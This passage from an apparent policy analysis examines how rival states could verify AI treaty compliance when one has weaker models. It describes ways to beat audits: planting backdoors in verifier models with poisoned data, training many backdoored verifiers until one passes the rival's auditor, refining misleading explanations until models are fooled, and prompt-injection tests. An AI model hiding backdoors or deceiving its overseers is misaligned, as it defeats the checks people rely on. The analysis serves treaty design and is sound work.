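If finding backdoors were like the tasks in CAISI's tests, American auditors would find half of some class of backdoors, and Chinese auditors would find one in 15 of the same class. Nobody seems to have checked whether finding backdoors is like those tasks.

The weaker side could make up some of the difference by making more attempts. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 a task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Forty independent attempts, each with a 6.6 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 93 per cent of the time. But attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, because they tend to miss the same things, and people would have to check every false alarm.

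Planting a flaw takes less skill than finding one. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant it, and if the theory behind signature-based backdoors is right, even a far more capable auditor could not find such a backdoor by asking the verifier questions. China could therefore hide some flaws from the United States even though China's models are weaker.

A lead in AI probably matters more to the side searching for hidden flaws than to the side hiding them, but the evidence from 2026 is thin. Claude Fable 5.1 identified more sabotage in research records than human auditors did, but the difference may have been due to chance. No published contest seems to have varied the gap in capability between the model that hides a flaw and the model that looks for it.

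A weaker auditor can do well if it knows where to look. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each one pointed to the flaw it repaired. In a treaty, the nearest equivalent would be a complete record of how the verifier was built, with every change marked. That record would help a weaker state more than extra weeks to examine the verifier's weights.

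The stronger state currently has another advantage, which comes from a difference in openness rather than skill. American engineers can download China's best public models and practise getting backdoors past them, while Chinese engineers cannot download the leading American models. If an auditor based on the Chinese models catches 90 per cent of backdoors, the Americans could train 50 backdoored verifiers, expect about five to pass, and deliver one of those. China could use an unreleased model as the auditor instead, but that model would probably miss many of the same backdoors as the public ones.

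### The stronger state as host

Suppose the United States is the host and China is the inspector. The Americans might have used a training method that no Chinese laboratory has discovered, and a verifier trained on Chinese practice files might not recognise it as a violation. The Americans could also have their best model write a misleading explanation for the records and revise it until it fooled every Chinese model they could download.

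Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that an inspected party that knows the tests in detail can "teach to the test", and suggests keeping the tests' contents secret from that party. Secrecy would help China as the inspector, but less than it would help an inspector with the better models, because the Americans could probably guess much of what a Chinese verifier would look for.

If the host has hashed its files and must keep them, the inspector can read them again later with a better verifier. With a steady lag of eight months, China would have a verifier about as capable as the model that disguised the violation eight months after the inspection, and might then find the violation. By that time the Americans would have had eight months' use of the forbidden model.

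### The stronger state as inspector

When the roles are reversed, China has to let in an American verifier that may be more capable than anything China could build. Narrow outputs still limit how much information the verifier can leak, however capable it is, so a weaker host should insist on them above all else.

A cleverer verifier could still choose more valuable bits to send, and a state with better hacking tools has a better chance of bypassing the limit. Existing secure hardware was designed for business customers. Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet that it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

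A weaker host would find it harder to answer false accusations. An American verifier might report a violation based on a pattern that no Chinese expert or model can detect. If China objected, the Americans could reply that Chinese tools were too crude to find it.

The two states could agree that an accusation counts only if the verifier shows the host evidence that the host's own specialists can check. This need not leak anything to the inspector, because the explanation can stay inside the barrier with the host's files. Checking evidence is often far easier than finding it, for instance when the verifier points to one line of code that trained a model in a forbidden way. However, some real violations would go unpunished because the evidence was too complicated for the host to follow, or because the host pretended that it was.

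### A verifier that the weaker state can build

One remedy is to use the least capable model that can do the job. If the verifier has eight billion weights, for example, both states have much stronger models to help examine it, so the difference between those models should matter less.

But how capable the verifier must be depends on the host as well as the task. CAISI tested whether hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents could take control of GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly available attacks ever succeeded. When an automated attacker adapted its instructions to the model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. This second test covered only one task, but it matters because a host with frontier models would certainly adapt its attacks.

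A modest verifier therefore suits an American inspection of China better than a Chinese inspection of the United States. The states could use a different verifier for each inspection, but China would then need the more capable one, and the United States, the country being inspected, would be best placed to build it.

China could instead train its own verifier, since its companies trained the models in the table. Training a small verifier would cost only a few million dollars, even if the training had to be reproducible. A state with no AI industry could start from an open model and be only months behind the frontier, but it would have to trust the Chinese company that made the model.

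If China trained its own verifier, it could draw only on what China knows, so the problem of the unfamiliar training method would remain. The verifier might also be less independent than it looks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A Chinese model distilled from an American one could have picked up some of the American model's hidden preferences, although this transfer was usually weak between different models.

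### Help from the stronger state

The United States could teach Chinese auditors its methods, give them its search tools or lend them computing power. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that agreements to transfer knowledge are possible today, but only if the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable. They expect better verification technology to help only slightly with that risk.

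American officials would have good grounds for refusing to share verification tools and training with China. China could use a tool that finds backdoors to learn which of its own would escape detection, and a course on reading advanced training logs would also teach some advanced training methods. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China would also have doubts, because an American search tool might overlook American backdoors.

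Harack and colleagues think that pooling resources in a common institution meets less political resistance than handing them over, and cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example from a sensitive field. To pool resources for verifiers, the two states could each contribute corrupted models to a shared collection for auditors from both sides to practise on. The auditors would learn to find flaws without learning how to train a frontier model. But each state would keep its best tricks for corrupting models out of the collection, so success on it would show only that auditors could detect the weaker ones.

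Shared software has a small precedent. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code together before running it on private data from more than one organisation. He believes they could use the approach at scale now. But all three wanted the demonstration to work, and none was trying to steal the others' secrets.

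### Auditors from other states

A weaker state could also borrow expertise. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that specialists from two governments can evaluate a model together and publish a common result within about a week of its release. But the two countries are allies, and they were testing a Chinese company's product. China would not be reassured if the same team approved an American verifier.

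Assembling a team that both states accepted would be hard. Few countries have auditors of that standard, and many of those that do are American allies. Auditors from a neutral country would bring their own judgement but would probably use American or Chinese models for much of the searching. If they sent their questions to an American company's closed model, the company could see what they were looking for.

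### A right to leave if the gap widens

A treaty could let the weaker state withdraw once the gap passes a fixed size. For the weaker state to use that right, both states would have to agree on how to measure the gap. If the limit had been six months in May 2026, China would have been well within it by DeepSeek's own figures but outside it by CAISI's.

Either state could also manipulate the measured gap by keeping its best model unreleased. The United States could do this to make the gap look small and hold China to the treaty, while China could do it to make the gap look large so that it could leave. A withdrawal would also free the stronger state from its limits when the weaker state had the most to fear from it.

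A wider gap could trigger more inspection instead. For each extra three months of gap, for example, the inspector could read a larger random sample of disputed files, and the host could have longer to examine the inspector's verifier. The stronger state might complain that it was being punished for succeeding, but the treaty would still limit its rival. The two states would still argue over how to measure the gap, though with less at stake.

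### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, but neither has produced a public commitment on verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned possible subjects for the dialogue, such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

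Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation.

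Bessent's remarks in November came closest to what a weaker auditor would need. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Advice on testing could help Chinese or American auditors, but it would not oblige either state to show the other its models, logs or code.

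Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though both promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

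Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He also says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. That closeness would help a verifier, because neither state would be examining a model far beyond its own abilities.
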